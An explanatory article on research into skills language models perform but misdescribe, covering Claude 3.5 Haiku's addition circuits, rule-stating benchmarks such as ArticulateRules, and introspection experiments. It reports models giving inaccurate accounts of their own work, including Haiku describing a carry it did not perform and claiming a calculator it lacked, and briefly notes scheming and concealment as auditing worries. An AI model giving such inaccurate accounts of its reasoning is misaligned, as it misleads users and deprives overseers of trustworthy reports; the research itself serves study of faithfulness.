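# Skills language models exercise but cannot describe or report

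## What counts as a skill a model cannot report

In April 2026, Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.7 read 125 words of an unpublished draft and correctly named the journalist Kelsey Piper as the most likely author. Piper wrote in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* that the reasons the model gave for such guesses were often "absolute nonsense".

Language models often do a task well but describe their method wrongly, partly or not at all. Researchers therefore measure the skill and the report separately. A skill is reliable success at a task on new inputs, which behaviour alone can establish. A report is the model's answer to a question about its rule, method, reasons, habits or current internal state. A report is faithful if it matches what produced the behaviour, and many plausible reports are not faithful. This matters because developers would like to find out what a model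 is doing by asking it.

Piper's case is only suggestive. One reader of the article proposed that the model had learned from its training data that Piper plays this guessing game, so she would be a good first guess for any text that sounds a little like her. *Claude knows who you are* (Stevens, 2026) weakens that explanation, because Claude also named Stevens from his prose, and he describes himself as a very minor internet figure. But neither writer could check what the model had responded to. Claude explained its guess to Piper by saying that effective altruists famously love a film she had reviewed. She doubts that they do, which casts doubt on the stated reason but leaves the real one unknown. Controlled studies avoid this problem by using tasks where the experimenter knows, or can set, what the model has to compute.

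People also have skills they cannot describe. Most can pick a familiar face out of a crowd without being able to say which features they recognized, and native speakers follow grammar rules they could not write down. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge, writing in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) argues that language models can have tacit knowledge too, as the philosopher Martin Davies defines it. A cyclist's skill is physical and has to be put into words, but a model's skill and its report are both text from the same network, so it is less obvious why the model would be unable to report its skill.

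### From question to answer

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the network computes a probability for every possible next token, a sampling program picks one, and the process repeats with that token added to the text. Each run of the network is called a forward pass. During a forward pass, each layer computes thousands of numbers, called activations, and whatever the model works out within that pass exists only in these activations.

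Hagendorff and Fabi (2025) built a 4,000-item benchmark for this silent reasoning in *Beyond Chains of Thought*. Written reasoning is called a chain of thought, which the model produces before its answer and reads back as input. A chain of thought looks like a report of the model's method and can be a working part of it, but sometimes it is neither a report nor a working part. In *Reasoning Theater*, the interpretability company Goodfire used probes (small classifiers that read a particular fact off a model's activations) and described models whose activations already revealed the final answer while the models were still writing out steps towards it.

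The models in these studies learn skills in one of two ways. Finetuning trains a finished model further on a chosen set of examples, which changes its weights, the stored numbers that determine what it computes. In-context learning leaves the weights unchanged, and the model learns the task from examples in the prompt. This difference affects what a good report proves, because with in-context learning the examples are still in view when the experimenter asks for the rule, so the model can work it out afresh, much as an outsider would. After finetuning, the only trace of the examples is in the weights.

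Experimenters can also change the activations directly. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) recorded a model's activations on a prompt in capital letters and subtracted its activations on a control prompt. The difference is a steering vector, a direction that pushes the model towards a concept (here "all caps") when added to its activations during another task. The experimenter then knows one fact about the model's internal state and can check whether the model reports it.

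### Five things to ask about

A request for an explanation can be a request for any of five things, and evidence that settles one may be worthless for another.

The simplest thing a model could report about a skill is the rule it follows. For example, a model that sorts strings of words into two groups might report that it accepts those containing "lizard". A statement of the rule behind the model's answers is called an articulation, and an experimenter can check it against those answers without examining the network's internals.

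The procedure the model used is harder to check, because different procedures can give the same answers. For example, a model can add 36 and 59 one way and describe another. Ryd's *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning* limits the possible procedures with a purpose-built task. The model receives two symbols. It must look up a number for each in one table, subtract the smaller from the larger, and find the colour that a second table gives for the difference. The instructions never mention subtraction. Both tables change with every example, so memorising them doesn't help, and it is hard to see how a model could succeed without subtracting.

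Someone may instead want to know what influenced a particular answer. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) examines a mistake Gemma-3-27B made when explaining a script that contained a function, randomNum(max, min). Gemma gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, when it is 2 to 11. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 when the researchers renamed the parameters a and b. So the original names caused the error, and a faithful explanation of Gemma's answer would have to mention them.

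Describing a habit that shows up across many answers is different from explaining a single answer. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) cites work in which models finetuned towards risky choices could describe that tendency when asked. Such a model might still be unable to explain why it made a particular risky choice.

The last thing a model might report on is its current internal state, such as whether someone has just added a steering vector. Its answers on ordinary tasks are of little use for checking such a report, so the experimenter has to measure or set the activations.

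### Measuring the gap

*Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans, 2024) gives a clear method for testing whether a model can report a rule it uses. The experimenters show a model labelled strings, have it label new ones, and ask it to state the rule. The skill score is the share of labels it gets right, and the report score is the share of its statements that a grader accepts. But the model may have learned a different rule from the experimenters', so a grader who only compares the statement with their rule may be using the wrong standard. A third score therefore measures how often the stated rule predicts the model's own answers, right or wrong. Sherburn and colleagues accept an unexpected rule that passes this test, which they apply both to ordinary inputs and to unusual ones, such as strings with the key word misspelled or translated.

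Unusual inputs can show that a model's reported rule is incomplete. In an invented example, a model learns to label messages "urgent" or "not urgent". The experimenter's rule is that a message is urgent if it contains the word "today" or names a clock time, and the model labels every test message correctly. When asked for its rule, it answers that urgent messages contain the word "today". The experimenter applies this stated rule mechanically to 100 ordinary messages and gets the model's own label for 96 of them. The four misses are messages like "Call me before 3 pm". The experimenter then tests 100 unusual messages, half with "today" and no clock time, and half with a clock time and no "today". The model correctly labels all of them urgent, but its stated rule predicts that label for only the first half, so the match drops to 50 of 100. The report has left out the clock-time half of the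 rule. Pooling the two sets would give a 73 per cent match and hide how much worse the stated rule does on the unusual messages.

Even the 96 needs a yardstick. If 90 of the ordinary messages are not urgent, an observer who always guesses "not urgent" matches the model 90 times without hearing any explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, correct for this with a measure they call normalized simulatability gain:

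gain = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

For the ordinary messages, the gain is (0.96 − 0.90) / (1 − 0.90) = 0.6, so the explanation removes 60 per cent of the errors the observer would have made. In the actual study, the observers were other language models, which saw a model's answer about one heart patient, for example, and had to predict its answer about a slightly different patient. Explanations helped for all 18 models, with gains from 0.11 to about 0.37. But roughly 6 to 15 per cent of explanations, depending on the model, led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In a driving dilemma, GPT-5.2 stayed on course and let four men die rather than swerve into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the sexes were swapped.

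A gain of this kind shows that an explanation carries information about behaviour, but the network may still have reached its answer by steps quite different from those the explanation describes.

A model can also score higher on explaining a skill than on performing it. GPT-4o, for example, explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly and then failed to write words that rhymed. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) found that seven models defined concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time, but after a correct definition they failed 40 per cent of the tasks that involved producing an example.

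### Why a report fails

When a model has a skill but reports it wrongly or not at all, the information may never reach the process that writes the report. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered the activations of eight models and asked each whether anything had changed, and none did better than chance. Yet probes trained on the same activations in two of the models detected the alteration with 95.8 and 75 per cent accuracy, so the information was in the network even though the models did not report it. After finetuning on altered and unaltered runs, one of the models answered almost perfectly, even for alterations it had not met in training. Information that is inaccessible to a model as released can therefore become reportable with further training.

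A model may also fail to report a skill because the question does not elicit information the model can access. Ryd trained the model gpt-oss-20b on an invented board game. It learned to play but kept saying that it did not know the rules. Ryd suspects that the training was so narrow that the model could use what it had learned only in prompts similar to those it trained on. Rewording the question or varying the training more would test this. Ferrara's finetuning result is ambiguous in the same way, because the training may have built a new path from activations to words or taught the model to use one it already had.

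A model may also withhold what it could report. Lindsey found some older Claude models reluctant to take part in introspective exercises, and versions trained to avoid refusals did better. Piper needed a longer prompt before Claude would name the author of an old college application essay, because it at first refused to identify a student. The models learned these refusals in training, but deliberate concealment would look much the same from outside. Ryd assumes that the models are not scheming, meaning that they do not hide their aims from their overseers. That assumption is easy to accept for a small model that plays board games, but an auditor looking for hidden aims cannot start from it.

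Finally, the model may use a different rule from the one the experimenter has in mind. Sherburn and colleagues give the example of a model that labels every test string correctly under the rule "contains the word 'lizard'" but actually uses "contains the word 'lizard' or 'zyrpluk'", where "zyrpluk" is a made-up word that never appears in the test. If the model reported this rule, a careless grader would mark a correct report wrong. No finite test can completely rule out such differences, so Sherburn and colleagues accept a close match between the model's labels and the intended rule, for example at least 90 per cent on kinds of unusual input not seen in training.

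### Being right without access

Correct reports warrant the same suspicion. Philosophers say someone has privileged access when they can know their own states in a way others cannot. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which people can recognise in themselves without watching their own behaviour. There are two ways a model can give a true report without such access.

A model can state a rule correctly by guessing. Ryd also trained models on a version of the table task that used addition instead of subtraction, and they stated the rule correctly a substantial fraction of the time. But they had guessed addition about as often before any training, so their correct answers were not good evidence that they could report what they had learned. A model can also be correct by repeating a phrase from training. Lindsey gives the example of a model that accurately describes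 itself as "a transformer-based language model" because training taught it to, without inspecting anything.

A model can also infer the answer from the visible input and output, as an outsider would. Comşa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, had models write a sentence and judge from it whether their temperature was high or low. Temperature controls how randomly the sampling program picks tokens. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, repeated the exercise but asked for factual or "crazy" sentences. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. They judged their own temperature no better than other models did from the same text. Song and colleagues compare this to a patient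 who learns of a fever by reading a thermometer, which anyone else in the room could also read.

The natural control is an outside observer who sees the same text. Mayne and colleagues ran a similar test and found that a model's own explanations predicted its behaviour better than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. They read this as a sign of privileged access. Introspection, in the sense that most experiments on internal states try to test, also requires the report to depend causally on the internal state it describes, so that a different state would have produced a different report. Some authors, including Lindsey, also require the model to represent the state as its own before putting it into words.

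## Adding 36 and 59: the stated method and the method used

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published in March 2025, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight production model, to add 36 and 59 and answer in one word. It answered 95. When they asked how it had got that, Haiku replied that it had added the ones to make 15, "carried the 1" and then added the tens. Schools teach this method, and it does give 95, but the researchers had also traced the computation behind the answer and found a quite different method. They took this as a simple case of a model that has a capability but no insight into how it works.

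### How to trace an answer

The tracing method comes from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025). Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a block of artificial neurons, which processes the information at each token. Single neurons are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a more interpretable replacement for the neuron blocks, made of 30 million units called features. Only about 235 features are active on an average token, and many have a recognisable meaning, such as "this number ends in 6".

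To trace one answer, the researchers run the stand-in on the prompt, copying the attention patterns from the original model and adding a correction wherever the stand-in's output differs from that of the original neurons. They then calculate which features pushed the model towards "95", which earlier features activated those, and so on back to the words of the prompt. Most contributions are tiny, and dropping the weak ones cuts the number of features about tenfold while losing roughly a fifth of the explained behaviour. The result is an attribution graph, a map of the features behind one answer and their influence on each other.

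The graph describes the stand-in, which could in principle reach the same answer by a different method than the original model. As a last step, the researchers therefore suppress a group of features in the original model, or swap in another group, and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

What a feature means is usually a matter of judgement, but with addition the researchers could determine it. They gave the model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted where each feature was active. A diagonal band on the plot means the feature responds to totals in a certain range, and a regular grid means it responds to certain final digits.

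### Two paths to 95

In the graph for 36 + 59, one path approximates the sum. Features for "add something near 57" feed a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which feeds another for a total near 92. A parallel path computes only the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a "6 plus 9" feature, which works like an entry in a memorised addition table and activates a feature for sums ending in 5. The two paths then combine to give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

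A network of this kind needs an intermediate step such as "6 plus 9" because it cannot go straight from two numbers to their sum. A feature becomes active when its inputs add up to more than some threshold. Suppose a feature for the sum 5 took its inputs directly from the two numbers and was active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 have the same combined total as the inputs for those two sums, so at least one of them must also pass the threshold. The feature would then be active for a sum that is really 4 or 6. Features for particular pairs of digits avoid this problem.

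Suppression tests in the original model mostly agreed with the graph. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, Haiku confidently answered 98. The total stayed about the same size, but its last digit became 8, as in 9 plus 9. Suppressing the final 9 gave 91 instead of the 92 expected from 6 plus 6, and the researchers warn against reading too much into the exact digits. Suppressing the rough-size features on either number weakened the estimate of the total but didn't affect the last-digit path.

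The "6 plus 9" feature was also active in a list of academic references with no visible arithmetic, just before the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so its 36th volume appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the "6 plus 9" feature with a "9 plus 9" feature, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This is good evidence that the model uses the feature to add, and that the feature isn't merely active when sums appear.

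Lindsey and colleagues also traced the "95" in the chat where Haiku explained itself and found the same kinds of features, so the mismatch applies to the answer Haiku was explaining. Its explanation was partly right, since the network did combine the 6 and the 9. But the traced paths contain no step that corresponds to adding 3, 5 and a carried 1, and the explanation leaves out the rough estimate. That estimate makes a separate carry unnecessary, because a total near 92 already includes whatever the carry would have added.

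### Learning to explain and learning to calculate

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learns the two abilities in different ways. It learns to explain sums by imitating human-written explanations in its training text, which describe how people add. It learns to calculate because training rewards correct predictions, regardless of how the network produces them. Nobody gives it a method for adding in a single forward pass, so it has to find one. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language account of the work, more tentatively says that the mismatch "may reflect" this difference.

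The suggestion is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. If it is right, Haiku would probably have described carrying the one no matter which method it had used. The same description from a model that did carry would then be true, but it would not be evidence that the model had any access to its own workings. The suggestion also fits the finding that models can define a concept correctly and then fail to apply it. That is another case where explaining a task and performing it are separate, though there the model fails at performing it.

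The addition example leaves open whether further training could connect a model's ability to calculate with its ability to explain the calculation. If the two are separate only because ordinary training text never describes how the model calculates, then training on such descriptions is the obvious remedy. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) examines whether models can learn to describe their internal representations and mechanisms, and whether a model explains itself better than other models explain it.

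Written working can match the computation even without such training. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku a problem that required the square root of 0.64, and the graph showed that it computed the square root of 64. Another problem required the cosine of 23,423, which Haiku cannot compute directly. Haiku wrote that it had used a calculator, though it had none, and the graph contained no sign of a calculation. The researchers could not rule out some hidden computation, such as favouring digits that are common in cosines, which are often close to 1 or −1. When the prompt suggested an answer, Haiku worked backwards from it instead.

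The cosine is a worse failure than the sum, because Haiku apparently had no method for it at all and described one anyway, whereas it did have a working method for the sum but described a different one. A reader who saw only the text could reject the calculator claim by knowing that Haiku had no calculator, but would have no similar way to tell that Haiku hadn't carried the 1.

### How other models add

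Other researchers have also found unfamiliar ways of adding, using different tools. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1-8B, three mid-sized models that got between 77 and 98 per cent of two-number sums right. They started from how the models encode a number *a*, and found that a short list of quantities captures most of what matters:

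*a*, together with cos(2π*a*/*T*) and sin(2π*a*/*T*) for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Each cosine and sine pair places the number on a circle, like a hand on a clock face with *T* hours. As the number increases, the hand goes round the circle and the first term rises steadily, which together trace a helix. To add, the model in effect turns each hand by the second number. On the ten-hour clock, 36 points to 6, and adding 59 turns the hand 9 hours further, past the top to 5. On the hundred-hour clock, the hand reaches 95. Nothing is carried when a hand passes the top, because a separate clock represents the larger amount.

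To check that GPT-J uses this code, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave it a sum with the wrong first number and replaced its activations for that number with a helix fitted to the right one. At the best layer, this raised the right answer's score by 7.21 points on average, compared with 8.34 for the complete activations for the right number and 3.09 for a polynomial fit with as many terms as the helix. They could not isolate the step that turns two helices into one, though they suspect it uses the identity cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*. The evidence for this method was weaker in Llama than in the other two models.

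Later work suggests that the mechanism extends beyond plain sums. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes a finding by Feucht and colleagues that Llama 3.1-8B uses the same set of circles for ordinary addition and for questions such as which month comes six months after August.

Ameisen and colleagues see the helix and their own two paths as largely compatible descriptions of the same kind of process. The small circles give the last digit, and the large circle and the steadily rising term give the size of the total. Some of Haiku's features, such as those for totals that begin with a 9, do not fit this description.

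Other models may add in a way closer to the schoolbook method. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, found separate groups of neurons for units, tens and hundreds in models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 families. In one example, while a model was adding 347 and 231 (578), they replaced the activity of its units neurons with activity from 261 + 512 (773), and the answer became 573. In Llama 3 8B, such swaps changed the answer as intended in 51 per cent of cases for the units, 33 per cent for the tens and 68.5 per cent for the hundreds. The tests used sums without carries, so they show column-by-column adding but not carrying, the step Haiku claimed to have performed.

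These studies support the claim that networks find their own methods, but none of them asked the models how they had added. They also suggest that whether Haiku's explanation was accurate depended partly on luck, because "I added each column" would be closer to the truth for Llama 3 than for Haiku.

### Carries inside the network and on the page

Researchers could establish that a model carries when it adds by finding a carry inside the network and showing that the model uses it. Finding one is not hard. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) trained probes on Qwen3-4B and found that a graded quantity related to carrying becomes readable around layer 24, along with the sums of the digits. But a probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it.

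Showing that a model uses a "carry the one" variable has been much harder. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods of interpreting networks, tests for one in a Llama model. When the experimenters swapped activations between sums with and without a carry, the results suggested that the variable appears in the middle layers. But the test failed completely when they swapped in activations from randomly chosen sums, so the original pairs had made the evidence for a carry variable look stronger than it was.

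Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, met the same difficulty. Dalton compared three versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, saved after successive stages of training: imitation of example answers, training on preferred answers, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Probes detected carries about equally well in the first and last versions. Dalton then tried two methods of flipping a carry inside the network, using sums where this should change only one digit of the answer. On 64 pairs of sums, the more successful method produced the expected answer in 1.6 per cent of cases for the first version and 12.5 per cent for the last, while the other method never produced it. Dalton notes that these failures could be due to the methods, so they do not prove that the model has no usable carry.

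The results differ when the model writes out its working before it answers. Dalton gave each version the written reasoning of the others and asked for the final answer. All three versions did better with reasoning from the last version than with reasoning from the earlier two, so later training had made the text itself more useful. The last version was also the only one whose accuracy rose significantly when it reasoned in writing. It gained 6.2 percentage points, though this was not significantly more than the first version gained.

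Dalton also blocked the model's attention to parts of its working. Blocking only the statement that used a carry did little more harm than blocking a random passage, perhaps because the model could recover the carry from the line before. In the last version, blocking both the line that worked out the carry and the line that used it changed the relevant digit significantly more often than blocking random pairs of lines did. This also disturbed other digits and sometimes kept the model from finishing, so the damage was not all due to a lost carry. Still, a written carry can help produce the answer that follows it. Haiku wrote about its carry only after it had answered, so that sentence could not have helped produce the answer.

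### How much one exchange can show

Lindsey and colleagues examined Haiku's calculation broadly, plotting features across 10,000 sums and finding the "6 plus 9" feature at work in citations and tables of astronomical measurements. The evidence about Haiku's explanation, however, is one exchange about one sum. That is too little to estimate a rate of misreporting, and results from a small model released in October 2024 are weak evidence about larger and newer ones. The case does show that the mismatch can happen in a widely used model on a task almost any adult can do, and the researchers themselves call their case studies existence proofs.

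A more serious worry is that the graphs are incomplete. The features reproduce the output of Haiku's neuron blocks with an error of about 22 per cent, and the graphs don't explain the attention patterns. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from those successes. Haiku could therefore have carried the one in a step that the graph missed. But the graph and the suppression tests together show that a rough estimate of the total helped produce the answer. Haiku's explanation omits that estimate, so it is incomplete even if Haiku also carried the one.

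Haiku may also have taken the question as a request for a valid method. A teacher who asks "how did you get that?" often wants a method the pupil can defend, and Haiku's reply would satisfy that teacher. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, points out that a model explains an answer in a separate, later computation, which may build a plausible story from the answer alone. The researchers traced how Haiku arrived at "95" but not how it produced the explanation, so this case doesn't show whether the explanation drew on the features that did the adding and misdescribed them, or never used them.

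On this reading, Haiku gave a good justification and the researchers mistook it for a failed report. Haiku would not have failed to introspect, because nobody had clearly asked it to. This reading would also fit the view of one commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, who thought the arithmetic case suggested a lack of introspection more than deception. But Haiku phrased its reply as an account of what it had done, and a user who believed that account would be wrong about how the model adds. A better test would ask explicitly about the computation behind the one-word answer, offer the schoolbook method and the two-path method as alternatives, and repeat this for many sums.

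## Sorting strings by a rule and stating the rule

Researchers had to trace a model's network to learn how it adds. They can avoid most of that tracing by choosing a rule themselves and teaching it to the model through examples. Sherburn and colleagues did this with ArticulateRules, a set of tasks that measures how often models can state the rules they use to sort text. They finished most of their research by June 2023, so the scores are out of date, but the problems they ran into still affect newer tests.

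### One item from ArticulateRules

ArticulateRules has 29 kinds of simple rule, such as "contains a digit", "repeats the word 'frog'" or "the words are in alphabetical order". For each rule, a program generates strings, usually of five words or digits, and labels them True or False. The prompt tells the model that the pattern is very simple and that plain English can express it. For the rule "contains the word 'card'", the strings include these:

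| String | Label |
|---|---|
| stick iron card differ foot | True |
| cardinal unit many allow stand | False |
| simple famous carte run truck | False |
| felt card continent | (for the model to fill in) |

The right answer for the last string is True. "Cardinal" and "carte" are there on purpose. Sherburn and colleagues devised 15 kinds of change to the strings, including translation, misspelling, capital letters and stray spaces. Without these changes the examples would not settle the rule, because most ordinary strings fit "contains the letters c-a-r-d" or "contains a word for a card in any language" just as well as the intended rule, and a model that stated either would be making a reasonable guess. The last string is also two words short, a change that the examples never show, so the model can't copy the answer from a similar case.

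Even the official rule does not fit every example. The same prompt labels the sentence 'The input contains the word "card".' as False, although the word appears in quotation marks. A model that answers "contains the word 'card'" gets full credit for a rule that is very nearly, but not exactly, correct.

The question about the rule comes in a separate prompt, which also contains labelled strings. In the multiple-choice version, the model chooses between the correct statement of the rule and one that the examples contradict. In the free-form version, it writes its own statement of the rule. The scores below are percentages, averaged over the three kinds of rule for which each model labelled strings most accurately. Curie is a smaller model from the same family as GPT-3.

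| Model | Labels, ordinary strings | Labels, unusual strings | Rule, multiple choice | Rule, free-form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curie | 93.8 | 76.1 | 43.8 | 1.0 |
| GPT-3 | 99.0 | 89.8 | 44.8 | 7.3 |
| GPT-4 | 100 | 93.1 | 100 | 71.9 |

GPT-3 labelled the strings almost as well as GPT-4 but stated the rule about a tenth as often. Curie's 1 per cent is one correct statement out of 96. Part of GPT-4's lead may come from its training to follow instructions, which this version of GPT-3 lacked.

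The question that asks for the rule shows strings with their correct labels, regardless of how GPT-4 would have labelled them, so GPT-4 could have worked out the rule afresh from those examples. Sherburn and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish this from introspection. GPT-4's score of 72 per cent therefore doesn't show that it used the rule it wrote down when it labelled strings itself.

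### A GPT-3 that sorted well and stated nothing

Sherburn and colleagues also finetuned GPT-3, because prompting alone did not make it reliable on most of the 29 kinds of rule. They first trained it on 300 labelled items and kept ten kinds of rule for which it then labelled ordinary strings without mistakes. They then trained it on 500 more items with unusual strings. The resulting model labelled both ordinary and unusual strings with over 90 per cent accuracy on all ten kinds of rule. When they asked it to state the rule in free form, it gave no correct answer in 200 attempts.

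They then trained the model on correct explanations for nine kinds of rule and tested it on the tenth, repeating this for each kind. It still scored 0 per cent on seven of the ten, and 5, 15 and 40 per cent on the others. It often identified the right word but gave the wrong rule. When the rule was that the string ends with "sharp", for example, it answered that the input contains the word "sharp" and a noun.

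On the multiple-choice questions, before any training on explanations, the model chose correctly only 8 per cent of the time for "does not start with" rules and 17 per cent for "does not contain" rules. Guessing would have scored 50 per cent, so the model was favouring the wrong option. Sherburn and colleagues warn that a model might pick the option that most resembles the strings, which would also make some of its correct choices worthless as evidence.

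Perfect labels do not prove that GPT-3 had learned the ten rules, so they do not show that it had learned rules it could not express. Sherburn and colleagues tested this by leaving one kind of change out of the training and testing on it afterwards. When they left out strings containing fake instructions, GPT-3 still scored over 90 per cent on all ten rules. It scored that high on six rules when they left out strings with stray spaces, and on only three when they left out Markdown formatting, such as asterisks around a word. So a model can score well on every kind of change it was trained on and still be using a rule that fails on a new kind. The final model was trained on all these changes, so its high scores do not rule out that it was using such a rule.

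Sherburn and colleagues also read hundreds of the statements by hand and found none that differed from the intended rule but matched the model's behaviour. They guess that finetuning added little more than a simple sorting step at the very end of the network, which the model could not put into words, but they did not test this.

The finetuned model also had 32 labelled examples in its prompt when it was asked to state the rule, and the researchers found that a person could work out any of the rules from 16. Its failure is therefore partly a failure to infer an easy rule from examples. A prompt with no examples would isolate what the model had learned in training, and later studies of functions learned by finetuning use such prompts.

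### Stating the rule first

*LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (Loo, Pavlick and Feiman, 2025), a study from Brown University, found a much closer match between rule and labels. It used a task from an earlier experiment with people. The learner sees a set of up to five objects, such as a medium blue rectangle, and says which of them are "wudsy". The learner then sees the right answers before moving to the next set, for 25 sets and about 75 objects in all. Of the 112 rules, 34 need only simple logic, as in "blue or small", and the other 78 depend on the rest of the set, as in "the only blue object". The *Journal of Memory and Language* accepted the study for its February 2026 issue, according to The Debrief's *Large Language Models Rival Humans in Learning Logical Rules, New Study Finds*.

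In one experiment, GPT-4 only labelled the objects. In the next, it also had to state its current rule before labelling each new set. The researchers turned each stated rule into computer code and compared the code's labels with GPT-4's. On the simple rules, 96.3 per cent of GPT-4's labels agreed with the rule it had just stated.

Loo and colleagues think the simplest explanation is that the statement and the labels come from a common representation inside the model. But GPT-4 wrote the rule before it started to label, so it could also have read the rule and applied it like any other instruction. Suppose a model that hasn't stated a rule labels objects by their general resemblance to earlier wudsy ones. If it labels first and then reports the rule "blue", an experimenter can find objects where the label and the rule disagree. If it writes "blue" first and then follows what it wrote, the two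 will agree perfectly, and the experimenter won't learn how the model labels when nobody asks for a rule.

Asking a model to state the rule before it sorts the strings tests whether it follows the rule it wrote. If it does, a user who reads the rule can predict how the model will sort other strings. Testing whether a model can describe a skill it already has requires asking it to sort the strings without writing a rule first, and then to state the rule it used.

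There is some evidence that the written rule changed GPT-4's behaviour. Over the last quarter of the objects, its accuracy on the simple rules was 98.7 per cent when it only labelled the objects and 93.4 per cent when it had to state a rule first, so its error rate rose about fivefold. On the harder rules, accuracy fell from 73.7 to 68.7 per cent. If GPT-4 had already been using the rules it wrote down, writing them should have barely affected its accuracy. The comparison uses only one run through each list, and the prompts differed, so it is suggestive at best.

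Many of the stated rules were also wrong. GPT-4's last statement was equivalent to the true rule for only 44.1 per cent of the simple rules and none of the harder ones. When the rule was "blue or small", GPT-4 finally stated it as small triangles or rectangles, which fitted 70 per cent of the labels it had seen. When the rule was "the unique object that is a blue circle", it finally stated "small blue circle", which fitted 98 per cent, so an experimenter who looked only at labels would have had almost no sign of the error.

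Agreement between rule and labels is a poor measure of self-knowledge for another reason. Loo and colleagues ran the same check on a conventional program that builds rules out of logical parts and uses them to label objects. Its labels agreed with its leading rule only 90.2 per cent of the time, less often than GPT-4's, because its designers had made it answer randomly some of the time to imitate people. The people in the original experiment also described their rules, generally in much less specific terms than the rules they seemed to be applying.

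### Checking the rule against unprompted labels

*Beyond Prediction* (Liu, Wan and Liu, 2026) compares a model's stated rule with the labels it gives when nobody has asked for a rule, a comparison the Brown study did not make. It tested four open models: Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.1-70B, Gemma-2-27B and Mistral-Small-24B. Each item in the task has seven or eight attributes, each rated low, medium or high. The hidden rule uses at most four of these attributes, and it may require that all of its conditions hold, that any one does, or that at least a set number do. The models saw 100 or 200 labelled examples, and the researchers checked that only one rule of the permitted kinds could fit them. A wrong stated rule therefore could not fit the evidence equally well, as it might have with fewer examples.

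When the models labelled new items directly, they were right 67 to 83 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the kind of rule. When the labels came from the rules they had stated, accuracy was 50 to 63 per cent (chance was 50). For Qwen, direct labelling was right and the stated rule wrong on 84 items, while the reverse was true on 18. The models were much more accurate when the researchers gave them the true rule, so the low accuracy came mostly from the rules they stated, not from difficulty applying a rule.

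Liu and colleagues also found that no model's statement ever named exactly the right attributes. The models listed too many, averaging between 6.6 and 7.5 of the seven or eight available. Asking them to reason in writing first, or to revise their answers, did not reliably help.

Here the labels contained information that the stated rules did not. The models may have labelled by rough similarity to the examples, rather than by a true rule they failed to express. Labelling by similarity beats guessing, fits their accuracy of 67 to 83 per cent, and has no short description. If so, the long lists of attributes were a clumsy but partly accurate description of a process in which nearly every attribute had some weight. Liu and colleagues did not examine the networks to find out.

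Putting a rule into words can also make a model's answers less accurate. *Think Through a Bottleneck* (2026) used puzzles from the International Linguistics Olympiad, in which the solver infers how a language works from a few translated pairs. Two models often did worse when they stated a rule and repeatedly refined it than when they answered directly. The paper attributes this partly to detail lost in the wording, with more lost at each revision, and partly to the clutter of rules, trials and corrections in a single prompt.

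### Setting up a task without words

Research on models' internal activations helps explain how a model can learn a task from examples without first putting it into words. In *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (2023), Hendel, Geva and Globerson gave models a few example pairs, such as countries with their capitals. They copied one layer's activations at the end of the prompt, which they called a task vector, and inserted them into a run that had a new country and no examples. With the task vector in place of the examples, the model could often name the new country's capital.

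Todd and colleagues, in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), traced the effect to a small number of attention heads, the units that make up the attention part of each layer. They averaged each head's output over many prompts for the same task and summed the averages. The sum, called a function vector, works much like a steering vector. Adding it to the activations on a prompt with no examples can make the model do the task, such as answering a word with its opposite.

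A written instruction can set up the same task as examples do, but apparently not in quite the same way. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) extracted function vectors from instructions and from examples. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, some attention heads mattered for both, while others mattered for only one. The two kinds of vector complemented each other when applied together.

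If examples and verbal rules work through partly different components, a model could sort strings correctly using components that have little connection to the words for the rule. That would explain the results of Liu and colleagues and the drop in accuracy in the Brown study. It is still a conjecture, because these experiments measured how well models performed tasks and did not require them to state anything, and understanding an instruction is a different task from writing one.

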